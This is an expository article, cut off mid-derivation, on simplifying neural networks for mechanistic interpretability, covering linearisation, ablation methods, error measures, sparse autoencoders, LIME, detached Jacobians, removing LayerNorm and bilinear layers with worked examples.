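# Simplifying neural networks to understand them: linearising, discretising, separating and describing their parts

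## What is being simplified and how error is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. A training program sets these constants by running the function on examples and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its outputs. Engineers don't choose the constants themselves, so they can build a network that works well without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how networks work by studying what happens inside them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

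Trained networks are hard to follow because their parts are nonlinear, take continuous values and affect one another. Researchers simplify them using heuristics, which are not guaranteed to work. Linearising replaces a nonlinear function with a linear one that matches it at one input, in one region or approximately everywhere. Discretising replaces continuous values with a small set of codes or states. Separating rewrites a system as parts that interact little enough to study one at a time. The result is a simplified model, also called a proxy, a surrogate or a replacement model. Researchers can then describe each of its parts in a short statement in ordinary language. These methods come from several lines of work, some concerned with explaining single predictions and others with mapping whole networks.

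### Layers, weights and activations

A network works in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the constants that training has set), adds up the products and passes the results on. The numbers that a network computes at some layer for a given input are its activations. Stacking layers that only multiply and add would gain nothing, because any chain of such steps equals a single step with different weights. Designers therefore put a nonlinear function between them. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

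ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit that applies such a function to its weighted sum is a neuron. Two neurons are enough to compute the distance between two numbers:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

We call this the distance network. Its first neuron has the weights 1 and −1, its second has −1 and 1, and the output layer adds the two activations. At the input (3, 1), the first neuron receives 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs 2, while the second receives 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. The network's output is 2 + 0 = 2.

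Large language models are bigger and have more kinds of parts. Nearly all of them are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call standard for such models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and predicts the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic around the residual stream, a running list of numbers that the model keeps at each position in the text. Every layer adds something to the stream, first through attention and then through a small two-layer network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

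x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes, for position i, a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

Here W_OV is a matrix of learned weights that determines what the head copies, and the numbers aᵢⱼ determine how much it copies from each position j. The head computes the aᵢⱼ by comparing the stream at i with the stream at every j through another learned matrix, then applying softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies ReLU or a smoother variant, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

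Before each of these blocks comes a normalisation layer, which keeps the numbers in a workable range:

LayerNorm(z) = ((z − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations in z, γ and β are learned lists, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and then took apart a research model far smaller than commercial ones. It has four layers with six heads each, a residual stream of 768 numbers, 3,072 neurons in each MLP, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and about 67 million weights.

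### Why this is hard to follow, and what each simplification costs

In a linear function, raising an input by one always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the values of the other inputs. But a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its summed input is negative, so small changes to its inputs have no effect until the sum turns positive. A layer of 100 such neurons allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear formula. Linearising replaces these formulas with one of them, or with a compromise between many, so the simplified model may be wrong wherever the true response departs from a straight line.

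Because activations are continuous, two inputs almost never produce exactly the same ones, so there is no finite list of states from which to tabulate what the network does in each. Discretising makes such a list possible by replacing the activations with a finite set of codes. But it discards all differences between values that share a code, and some of those differences may have affected the output.

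Interaction is mostly a matter of counting. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, and the number of larger groups grows faster still. With 25,000 parts there are already some 312 million pairs, far more than anyone can hold in mind. They ask for a property they call independent additivity: the explanation of several parts together should be, approximately, the sum of the explanations of each part. If e(z) stands for the explanation of z, then

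e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A separation that has this property lets a reader learn the parts one by one. The approximation ("≈") leaves out whatever the parts do only in combination, which can be a lot in a transformer. The residual stream is the only channel between components, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition, and each component receives the sum of everything earlier components have added to the stream.

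Bushnaq and colleagues add that any stand-in built from a different kind of function than the network may predict the network's activations well but still be hard to relate to the weights and nonlinearities that compute them. That makes it difficult to know which weights to edit to change a given behaviour, or what the network will do on data unlike the data used to build the stand-in. Their method therefore splits the weights themselves.

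### Decomposition, description, validation

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is a network, an engine or a piece of software. For a network, the researcher first breaks it into simpler parts (decomposition), then forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts work together (description), and finally checks whether those hypotheses predict what the network does (validation). If they don't, the researcher looks for better descriptions or a better decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues complain that papers have often skipped most of the validation and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

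Linearising, discretising and separating are used mainly in decomposition, which divides a network into parts. A network's visible parts, such as neurons and attention heads, are poor units because a single one often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. One cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers therefore have to construct the parts themselves, and these three heuristics are ways of doing so.

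One heuristic often makes the next possible. Linearising a function also separates it, because a linear function is a sum with one term per input. LayerNorm is nonlinear because σ depends on the activations, but Ferrando and colleagues note that treating σ as a constant leaves only multiplication and addition. The model applies one more normalisation just before the unembedding, as the equations in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) show. Treating σ as a constant there makes every logit a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. Each term includes only a direct contribution, so the term for a head in the first layer omits that head's effect on the inputs to every later component.

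Some groups try to build networks that need less simplifying. Sharkey and colleagues mention models trained to pass their activations through a discrete code, and others from which researchers removed the normalisation layers. Many earlier attempts to make activations interpretable during training reduced performance too much.

### Choices to make first

Before simplifying anything, a researcher has to specify which behaviour to study. One commonly studied task is completing sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, correctly completes them with "John". A human chose this task, and the network may not handle it as a single task. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that performance varies widely within such tasks, so a simplified model can match the network well on average but poorly on most individual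 sentences.

The choice of inputs matters as much. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack good features for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have them. The chat model could refuse in both cases, but the researchers had collected its activations on different text.

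A simplified model can be used to explain a network's behaviour on one input or on all of them. *ILLC* (2025), which compresses small networks by merging neurons, gives a formula for the error in each case. Global error is the sum, over a whole dataset, of the squared differences between the network's outputs and those of the simplified model. Local error multiplies each term in that sum by a weight π(x′, x), which is large when the test input x′ is close to the input x being explained. A simplified model can have low local error but high global error.

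*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) generalises this to any region of inputs. It first takes a class of candidate models and counts as approximations those whose error on the region is close to the lowest achievable. An explanation is an approximation that is also simple.

How much error is tolerable depends on the use. Someone who wants a monitor to flag one kind of behaviour can tolerate more error than someone who wants a proof. Bushnaq and colleagues face a version of this question when they ask how well the parts they divide a network into must work when an adversary chooses which ones to switch off. They say they have no fully satisfying answer, and suggest considering which changes people will realistically make to the network, and on which data.

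### Ablation

Most measurements of a component's importance rest on ablation: remove the component, or set it to a neutral value, and see what changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation loss gap of a component A in a model M as

Δ = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P is the average loss on the chosen task, taken against the full model's own predictions.

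Running the network without A still requires some value in place of A's output, because later components take it as input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network, with no particular reason to be considered neutral. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant head may also push the inputs of later, relevant components outside the range they received in training. For this reason, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as the harsher method.

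Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the damage from misleading replacement values "spoofing". Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant replacement value that hurts the model's predictions least. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the gap under optimal ablation was, for the median component, 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives the smallest gap by construction, but the size of the difference shows that, for a typical component, most of the importance measured by zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value. Importance scores are therefore hard to interpret unless they are reported with the ablation method.

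### Measures of error

A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, so the natural comparison is between two probability distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the probability that the original network gives to token t, and Q(t) the probability under the simplified model, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

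The other common measure brings in the text itself. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers substitute the simplified model for the original, or for one layer of it, and report the rise:

ΔCE = CE(simplified) − CE(original)

The rise in loss and the KL divergence can disagree. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the simplified model gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the first token is the one that comes next. Both models have a loss of −ln 0.7, about 0.36, so the rise is zero. The KL divergence is about 0.07, because the simplified model has swapped the probabilities of the other two tokens. KL divergence is the stricter test of whether the simplified model behaves like the original.

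A raw rise in loss is also hard to judge. Is 0.1 a lot? *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares one model at several stages of training, found smaller rises at the early stages simply because the loss there was high to begin with. Many papers therefore put the figure on a scale:

loss recovered = (CE(zero) − CE(simplified)) / (CE(zero) − CE(original))

CE(zero) is the loss after zero ablation of the layer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the substitute matches the original, 0 means it does no better than zeros, and a negative score means it does worse than zeros.

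The weakness is the bottom end. Zeroing the whole residual stream ruins a model so completely that almost any substitute looks excellent beside it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more demanding yardstick, since named "pretraining compute recovered". Let L(C) be the original network's loss at the point in its training when it had used an amount C of computation. Find the C* at which L(C*) equals the loss of the simplified model. Then

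pretraining compute recovered = C* / C(full training)

An autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on one layer of GPT-4, scored 98.2% against zero ablation and 10% by compute. The second score means that when the autoencoder's output replaced the layer's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues' figures for their 67-million-weight model show how the two scales relate. They split the model's weight matrices into thousands of small components and trained a second network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much each component matters on each input.

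| What remains in the model | Loss | Rise | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Components weakened at random, the less important ones most | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

Loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly at the end, so a rise of 0.01 undoes roughly the last sixth of the training computation. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% for a whole model with Gao's 10% for a single layer, but warn that the comparison assumes the two models were trained about equally efficiently. The large difference in size between the models is another reason for caution.

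All of these measures compare outputs. A simplified model can pass them and still be wrong about the mechanism, so the word "faithfulness" needs a qualifier. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps also match. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned addition in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, a way of working with waves. An explanation based on carrying could predict every answer correctly without describing anything that happens inside the network. *ILLC* uses a separate "structural" measure to try to catch such cases, comparing the activations of the merged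 neurons with those of the neurons they replaced.

### Sparsity and description length

Low error is easy to get by simplifying nothing, so a second number has to record how simple the account is. The commonest is the count of active components on an input, written L₀:

L₀ = number of components whose activation is not zero

Researchers count the components a model needs for each token and average that count over many tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their model needed an average of 205 components per token, or 2.1% of the 9,972 that were ever used. Comparing these counts across methods takes care, because one method's component may contain many more weights than another's.

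The number of active features per input can be a misleading measure, because a dictionary can keep it low and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation, which needs only one active feature per input and makes no error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues fix this by charging for the size of the dictionary as well. Imagine sending an activation to a friend who already holds the dictionary and will accept an error of up to ε. The message has to name each active feature and give its strength. With D features in the dictionary, naming one takes log₂ D bits, and if each strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

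DL ≈ L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

Among accounts whose error stays below ε, the best is the one with the shortest description. For a published autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for the strength of each, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, while the raw list loses nothing.

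Under this formula, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit to each feature's name, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of active features from 65 to 62 or fewer at the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and held the reconstruction error fixed. The largest dictionaries had few active features, and these looked like whole digits copied from the data. The smallest had features that looked like small fragments. An intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes, which several digits can share. The result is encouraging, but the images were very simple and the features were judged by eye.

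Whether short descriptions are easier to understand is a separate question. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls the optimistic view a conjecture that the field usually leaves unstated, and notes that if a network has no simpler account, the sign would be that every attempt to compress it fails. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that people want a short description of the computation, whereas an autoencoder shortens the description of activations and their own method shortens the description of the weights in use on an input. They regard both as proxies for what people want, and they know of no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

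## Linearising a network around one input

The most direct way to linearise a network is to choose one input and work out how the output responds to small changes in it. The result is a table of numbers called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit of change in input j:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ / ∂xⱼ

A network with 784 inputs and two outputs therefore has a Jacobian with two rows and 784 columns. The software that people use to train networks can compute it, so the method needs no extra training. If x* is the chosen input, the linear stand-in for the network is

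f(x) ≈ J(x*) · x + b, where b = f(x*) − J(x*) · x*

The constant b makes the two sides agree at x*. A researcher can then study the matrix instead of the network. A large entry means the output is sensitive to that input, and a zero means small changes to that input have no effect.

At the input (3, 1), the distance network outputs 2. Raising x1 to 3.1 raises the output to 2.1, and raising x2 to 1.1 instead lowers it to 1.9. The Jacobian is [1, −1], b is zero, and the linear form is x1 − x2. This form is correct wherever x1 exceeds x2, even at (100, 4). At (1, 3) it gives −2, but the network outputs 2.

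### Why a ReLU network is linear in regions

The linear form has no error at all up to the line x1 = x2 and then fails, because of how ReLU works. Applying ReLU amounts to multiplying a neuron's summed input by a switch s:

ReLU(z) = s · z, with s = 1 if z > 0 and s = 0 otherwise

Write S for a matrix with one layer's switches on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network with one hidden layer then computes

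f(x) = W₂ S (W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂ S W₁) x + (W₂ S b₁ + b₂)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases, constants that many networks add to their weighted sums. The formula is nonlinear only because S depends on x. As long as x changes without flipping a switch, S stays the same and the network is one matrix times x plus a constant. Deeper networks have more factors of the same kind.

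*Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) describes linearising a network around one input as temporarily deleting every neuron that outputs zero. The remaining neurons form a chain of linear steps, which combine into a single linear step. The same method works for max pooling, a step in image networks that keeps only the largest of several numbers, if the analyst also treats the neurons with smaller outputs as switched off.

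Each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. A neuron in the first layer switches on where a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some value, so its boundary is flat. Once the first layer's switches are fixed, the inputs to the second layer are also linear in x, so the boundaries there are flat too. A region is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality for each neuron, so if two inputs have the same pattern of switches, every input on the straight line between them has it too.

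Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove this and turn it into a method they call OpenBox. For each training example, OpenBox records which neurons are on. If the pattern is new, it multiplies the weight matrices together with the switches in place, which gives the region's linear classifier in closed form:

F(x) = softmax(Ŵx + b̂)

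It stores Ŵ and b̂ along with the inequalities that bound the region. If the pattern has come up before, the classifier is already in the list. Each row of Ŵ holds the weights for one class. The coefficients of the inequalities show which properties of an input put it in that region rather than a neighbouring one.

Far fewer patterns occur than the 2ᴺ that N hidden neurons allow, because the neurons' states depend on one another. In the distance network, the two neurons can't both be on, because that would require both x1 > x2 and x2 > x1. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden neurons on 20,000 points in a plane and found 266 of the 4,194,304 possible patterns. Networks with ten hidden neurons had 78 of 1,024 possible patterns when they separated pictures of ankle boots from bags, and 23 when they separated coats from pullovers.

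Coats and pullovers are the harder pair to tell apart. A single linear classifier for all the pictures got 83.9% of the test images right, and the ReLU network got 86.8%, but the weights in the network's exact linear form were cluttered and hard to read. Chu and colleagues then trained another network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. It scored 86.7%, and its weights highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulder of a pullover. One region of this network contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training pictures, so it was very nearly a single linear classifier. In this case, the readable weights came from training a different network, and the exact linear form of the original didn't help much.

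### Dividing the output among the inputs

A linear form is a sum, which suggests reading off each input's contribution as its weight times its value. At (3, 1) the contributions in the distance network are 3 and −1. When b is not zero, though, part of the output belongs to no input. (In a ReLU network without biases this problem doesn't arise, and the Jacobian times the input gives the whole output. Arcadia Science, a biotechnology company, applies such linear mappings to models of gene expression and of the link between genotype and phenotype.)

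Szymanski and colleagues share out the constant by first finding c, the nearest point at which the linear form equals zero, and measuring every input from there:

νⱼ = (xⱼ − cⱼ) · wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of input j in the linear form. For the distance network at (3, 1), c is (2, 2), and the contributions are 1 and 1. Both divisions add up to 2 and use the same correct weights, but in the first x2 reduces the output, and in the second it supplies half of it. They differ only because they use different starting points, and the Jacobian contains no information about which starting point to choose.

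Images pose a more practical difficulty. Szymanski and colleagues mapped these contributions for VGG16, a well-known image classifier, and found that the maps gave a poor picture of what was going on inside the network. A single pixel means little on its own, and the network responds to patterns across groups of pixels.

### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) fits a linear model without using the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on each, and chooses the linear model that best matches the outputs, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. This works for any classifier that a user can run, including one whose weights are secret.

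The result depends on how far the altered copies stray. In a simple version for the distance network, hold x2 at 1, draw x1 evenly from the range 3 − r to 3 + r, and give every sample the same weight. While r is at most 2, all samples lie on one side of the bend and the fitted slope is exactly 1. For larger r the slope is

slope = 3/r − 4/r³

| Range of x1 | Fitted slope | Fitted output at (3, 1) |
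|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 to 7 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| −7 to 13 | 0.30 | 5.2 |

With the widest range, the fitted model overestimates the output at the input it is supposed to explain and makes x1 look almost irrelevant. The true slope is 1 on one side of the bend and −1 on the other, and the fit averages the two. This average may be useful for describing how the output tends to vary over a broad range, but it is a poor explanation of what the network did at (3, 1).

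Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't always help. For boots and bags, most of the network's predictions were close to 0 or 1, which Chu and colleagues say leaves LIME very little slope to measure. They compared LIME with OpenBox on 600 test pictures from each pair of classes, because LIME was too slow to process the full sets within 24 hours. The predictions of LIME's linear models differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags, and greatly for coats and pullovers. Some fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so they could not be probabilities. When Chu and colleagues set the pixels each method weighted most heavily to zero, the network's predictions changed more for OpenBox's pixels than for LIME's. The comparison favours OpenBox, which uses the network's weights while LIME uses only its outputs, but it shows that the error from sampling is large enough to matter even for a network with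 ten hidden neurons.

### Holding terms constant in a language model

Modern language models mostly use smooth activation functions, whose slope changes continuously, so these models are not exactly linear in any region. Attention and normalisation are nonlinear too.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) linearises large language models differently. Each operation in these models can be written as A(x) · x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a chosen text, fixes every A(x) at its value from that run, and lets only the remaining x vary.

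| Operation | Formula | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √var(x) | The denominator |
| Gated activation (Swish) | x · sigmoid(βx) | The sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V | The softmax, which gives the attention weights |

In the last row, Q and K are the two sets of numbers the head compares, d is their length, and V is what it copies. V is a matrix of weights times x, so it is already linear. Qwen 3 uses Swish. Gemma 3 uses GELU, a similar function, and Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, in which a gate multiplies a separate linear term. Golden holds the nonlinear factor constant in GELU and SwiGLU too.

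Programmers call this "detaching" a term, because they instruct the differentiation software to ignore its dependence on the input. The resulting "detached Jacobian" J⁺ has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents that token, and adding the products gives the output embedding, the list from which the model computes its next-token scores:

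y* = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ(x*) · xᵢ*

Golden tested this on versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the largest with 14 billion weights. In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the true output.

A single Swish neuron with β = 1 shows why. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so the output is 1 × 0.731 = 0.731. Holding the sigmoid at 0.731 gives the linear function 0.731x, which has the same output at x = 1. The ordinary derivative there is 0.928, because raising x also raises the sigmoid, so multiplying the derivative by x gives 0.928 instead of the true output. The other operations also keep their true outputs when their factors are held at the values from the run. A chain of linear steps without added constants is itself linear, which is why the method needs models whose linear layers have no biases.

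The tiny error therefore comes only from rounding. The equation holds by algebra, even for an untrained model with random weights, so its accuracy is no evidence that the matrices describe anything meaningful.

Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, the detached Jacobian also doesn't measure sensitivity. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the Swish neuron's output rises by 0.094. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.093, and the detached one predicts 0.073. But multiplying the detached Jacobian by the input gives the output, which isn't true of the ordinary Jacobian.

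There is also more than one way to choose what to detach. For the product a · b at a = 2 and b = 3, fixing a at 2 gives the linear form 2b, which attributes the whole output of 6 to b, while fixing b at 3 gives 3a, which attributes it all to a. Both forms reproduce the output exactly. SwiGLU contains such products, so a researcher who held the other factor constant would get different matrices with the same perfect reconstruction. Golden treats gates and attention weights as constants and the content they act on as the variable, which is a natural choice, but exact reconstruction doesn't require it.

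### What the singular vectors contain

Each matrix for the Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or more than nine million entries. To make it readable, Golden applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

J⁺ = Σₖ sₖ · uₖvₖᵀ

Each term measures how far the input points along the direction vₖ, multiplies the result by the number sₖ, and adds that much of the direction uₖ to the output. To put the directions into words, Golden finds the input tokens whose embeddings are closest to vₖ and the output tokens that score highest when uₖ is passed through the unembedding.

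The Llama model predicts "most" as the next word after "The bridge out of Marin is the". The leading output directions gave "most" and "first". The leading input directions gave variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some tokens with no clear connection to the text. Golden also decomposed the computation up to each layer of the largest Qwen model, which continues the same text with "only". The words from the early layers were unintelligible. From about layer 25 they included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" was prominent in the later layers.

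The number of terms that matter is small. Golden measures it by the stable rank:

R = Σₖ sₖ² / s²(largest)

A stable rank of 1 means that a single term makes up the whole matrix. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in a Qwen model and 1.06 in a Llama model. The matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama.

This low rank is a real finding, because the algebra doesn't require it. The word lists are weaker evidence, because someone has to read them and decide which words fit, and most contain a few tokens that fit nothing. Golden reports that the leading output direction in both models tends to hold common words that fit the grammar, and counts 21 of the 100 phrases as examples.

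Golden's other test used the matrices to change what a model writes. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated text, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. A Qwen model that read "Here is a painting of the" then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, and a Gemma model invented a Broadway show named after the bridge. Golden takes this as a sign that the matrices capture real concepts. But the published results are three pilot examples, and the matrices' low rank could explain them more simply, because a matrix dominated by one term pushes almost any input towards the same output direction. The experiment also illustrates a limit of the linear form, since the matrix from one text poorly predicted what the model does with another. Without the intervention, the Qwen model's continuation had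 nothing to do with bridges.

### Signs that the linear form is misleading

A large change in the weights after a tiny change in the input is a warning sign. At (2.01, 2) the distance network's linear form is x1 − x2, and at (2, 2.01) it is x2 − x1. The output is 0.01 at both points, but every weight has changed sign. Chu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the weights for each test picture with those for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave identical weights for about half of the pictures, because each of these lay in the same region as its neighbour. LIME's explanations were less consistent than OpenBox's throughout. A simple precaution is to linearise at several nearby inputs and trust only the weights that stay roughly the same.

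The detached Jacobian would fail this check. Golden reports that it becomes extremely different a short distance from the original input. This matters less for the space between embeddings, since a language model only ever receives the embeddings of real tokens. But replacing one word moves the input to another embedding, where a linear form valid only at the original point does not apply, so Golden recomputes the matrices for every text.

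A network can also have too many linear forms for them to make it easier to understand. Chu and colleagues' networks had at most 22 hidden neurons and a few hundred regions, and one region often held most of the data. In the worst case, every input falls in its own region, so there are as many classifiers as inputs. This is always the case for language models under Golden's method. An eight-token text takes about ten seconds on the smaller Llama model and yields eight matrices containing about 75 million numbers in total. A faster approximation finds only the 16 largest terms of each matrix, for texts of up to 100 tokens. Golden suggests collecting the results across a dataset and looking for regularities, but has not yet done so.

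The last problem arises only when terms are held constant. In the sentence about Marin, the detached Jacobian can show that the token "bridge" contributed to the prediction. It can't show why a head gave "bridge" a large attention weight and another word a small one, because it holds those weights constant. If the prediction depended mainly on how the model set those weights, the linear form leaves out the part that needed explaining. Attribution graphs, which trace the contributions of features on one input, usually hold attention constant too and so have the same limitation. The ordinary Jacobian does include the effect of an input on the attention weights, but only for small changes, and it combines that effect with all the others in a single number.

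## Replacing nonlinear layers with simpler ones

Researchers can replace a nonlinear layer once with a simpler layer that should work on any input, instead of computing a new linear form for every text. They have removed normalisation layers from trained models, built MLPs that use multiplication instead of ReLU, and trained sparse substitutes for the MLPs in existing models.

### Removing normalisation

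The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation σ, which analysts often hold constant at its value from a single run. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, make it constant for all inputs:

FakeLN(z) = ((z − μ) / σ_avg) ⊙ γ + β

Here σ_avg is a constant, the average of σ over many tokens. Replacing every normalisation layer at once damages GPT-2 beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore replace one layer, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until the loss settles, and then move on to the next. They also add a loss term that penalises differences in σ between positions in the text. The constant becomes a good approximation partly because training changes the network to fit it.

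They did this to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps but kept its normalisation. The losses below were measured on The Pile, a large text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that are missing from the fine-tuning text.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | Fine-tuned, normalisation removed |
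|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalisation raises the loss by about 0.01 to 0.06 compared with the control. For GPT-2 Large, most of the total rise comes from the fine-tuning itself. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the control, so normalisation seems to make a small but lasting contribution.

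GPT-2 XL without normalisation fails badly on a few sequences of the kind that the filter removes. On the unfiltered collection, its average loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original model, but its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. The average was so high because the model was extremely overconfident on those sequences.

In return, removing normalisation lets researchers calculate a component's direct effect on the output exactly. The usual shortcut holds σ constant and takes one term per attention head as that head's effect. The true direct effect is found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again, which also changes σ. In the original GPT-2 Small, the shortcut's error averaged 49% of the true effect's size. In the model without normalisation, the error is zero because there is no σ to change. But attribution patching, which uses gradients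 to estimate an intervention's effect, became no more accurate, which suggests that its errors come mainly from other nonlinear parts.

The new models also differ slightly from the originals. Earlier research had identified "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 that appeared to work through normalisation. Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons were inactive after normalisation was removed, so someone who studied the simplified model in place of the original would miss them.

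### Bilinear layers

An MLP can't simply lose its activation function, because it would collapse into a single linear step. A bilinear layer drops the activation function but stays nonlinear by multiplying two linear results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

This is a quadratic function, so doubling x quadruples the output. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) shows how to take such a layer apart using linear algebra. Let w and v be the rows of W and V that produce one output. Then

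g(x) = (w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs. Since x1·x2 equals x2·x1, only the sum of the two entries for a pair matters, and we can share it equally between them:

B = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

B is symmetric, and any symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches without turning. If qᵢ is the i-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is its eigenvalue (the amount of stretching), the output is

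xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ·x)²

Take a layer that multiplies two inputs, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). B then has zeros on its diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places. Multiplying B by (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), so the eigenvalue is 0.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the eigenvalue is −0.5. Scaling both eigenvectors to length 1 gives

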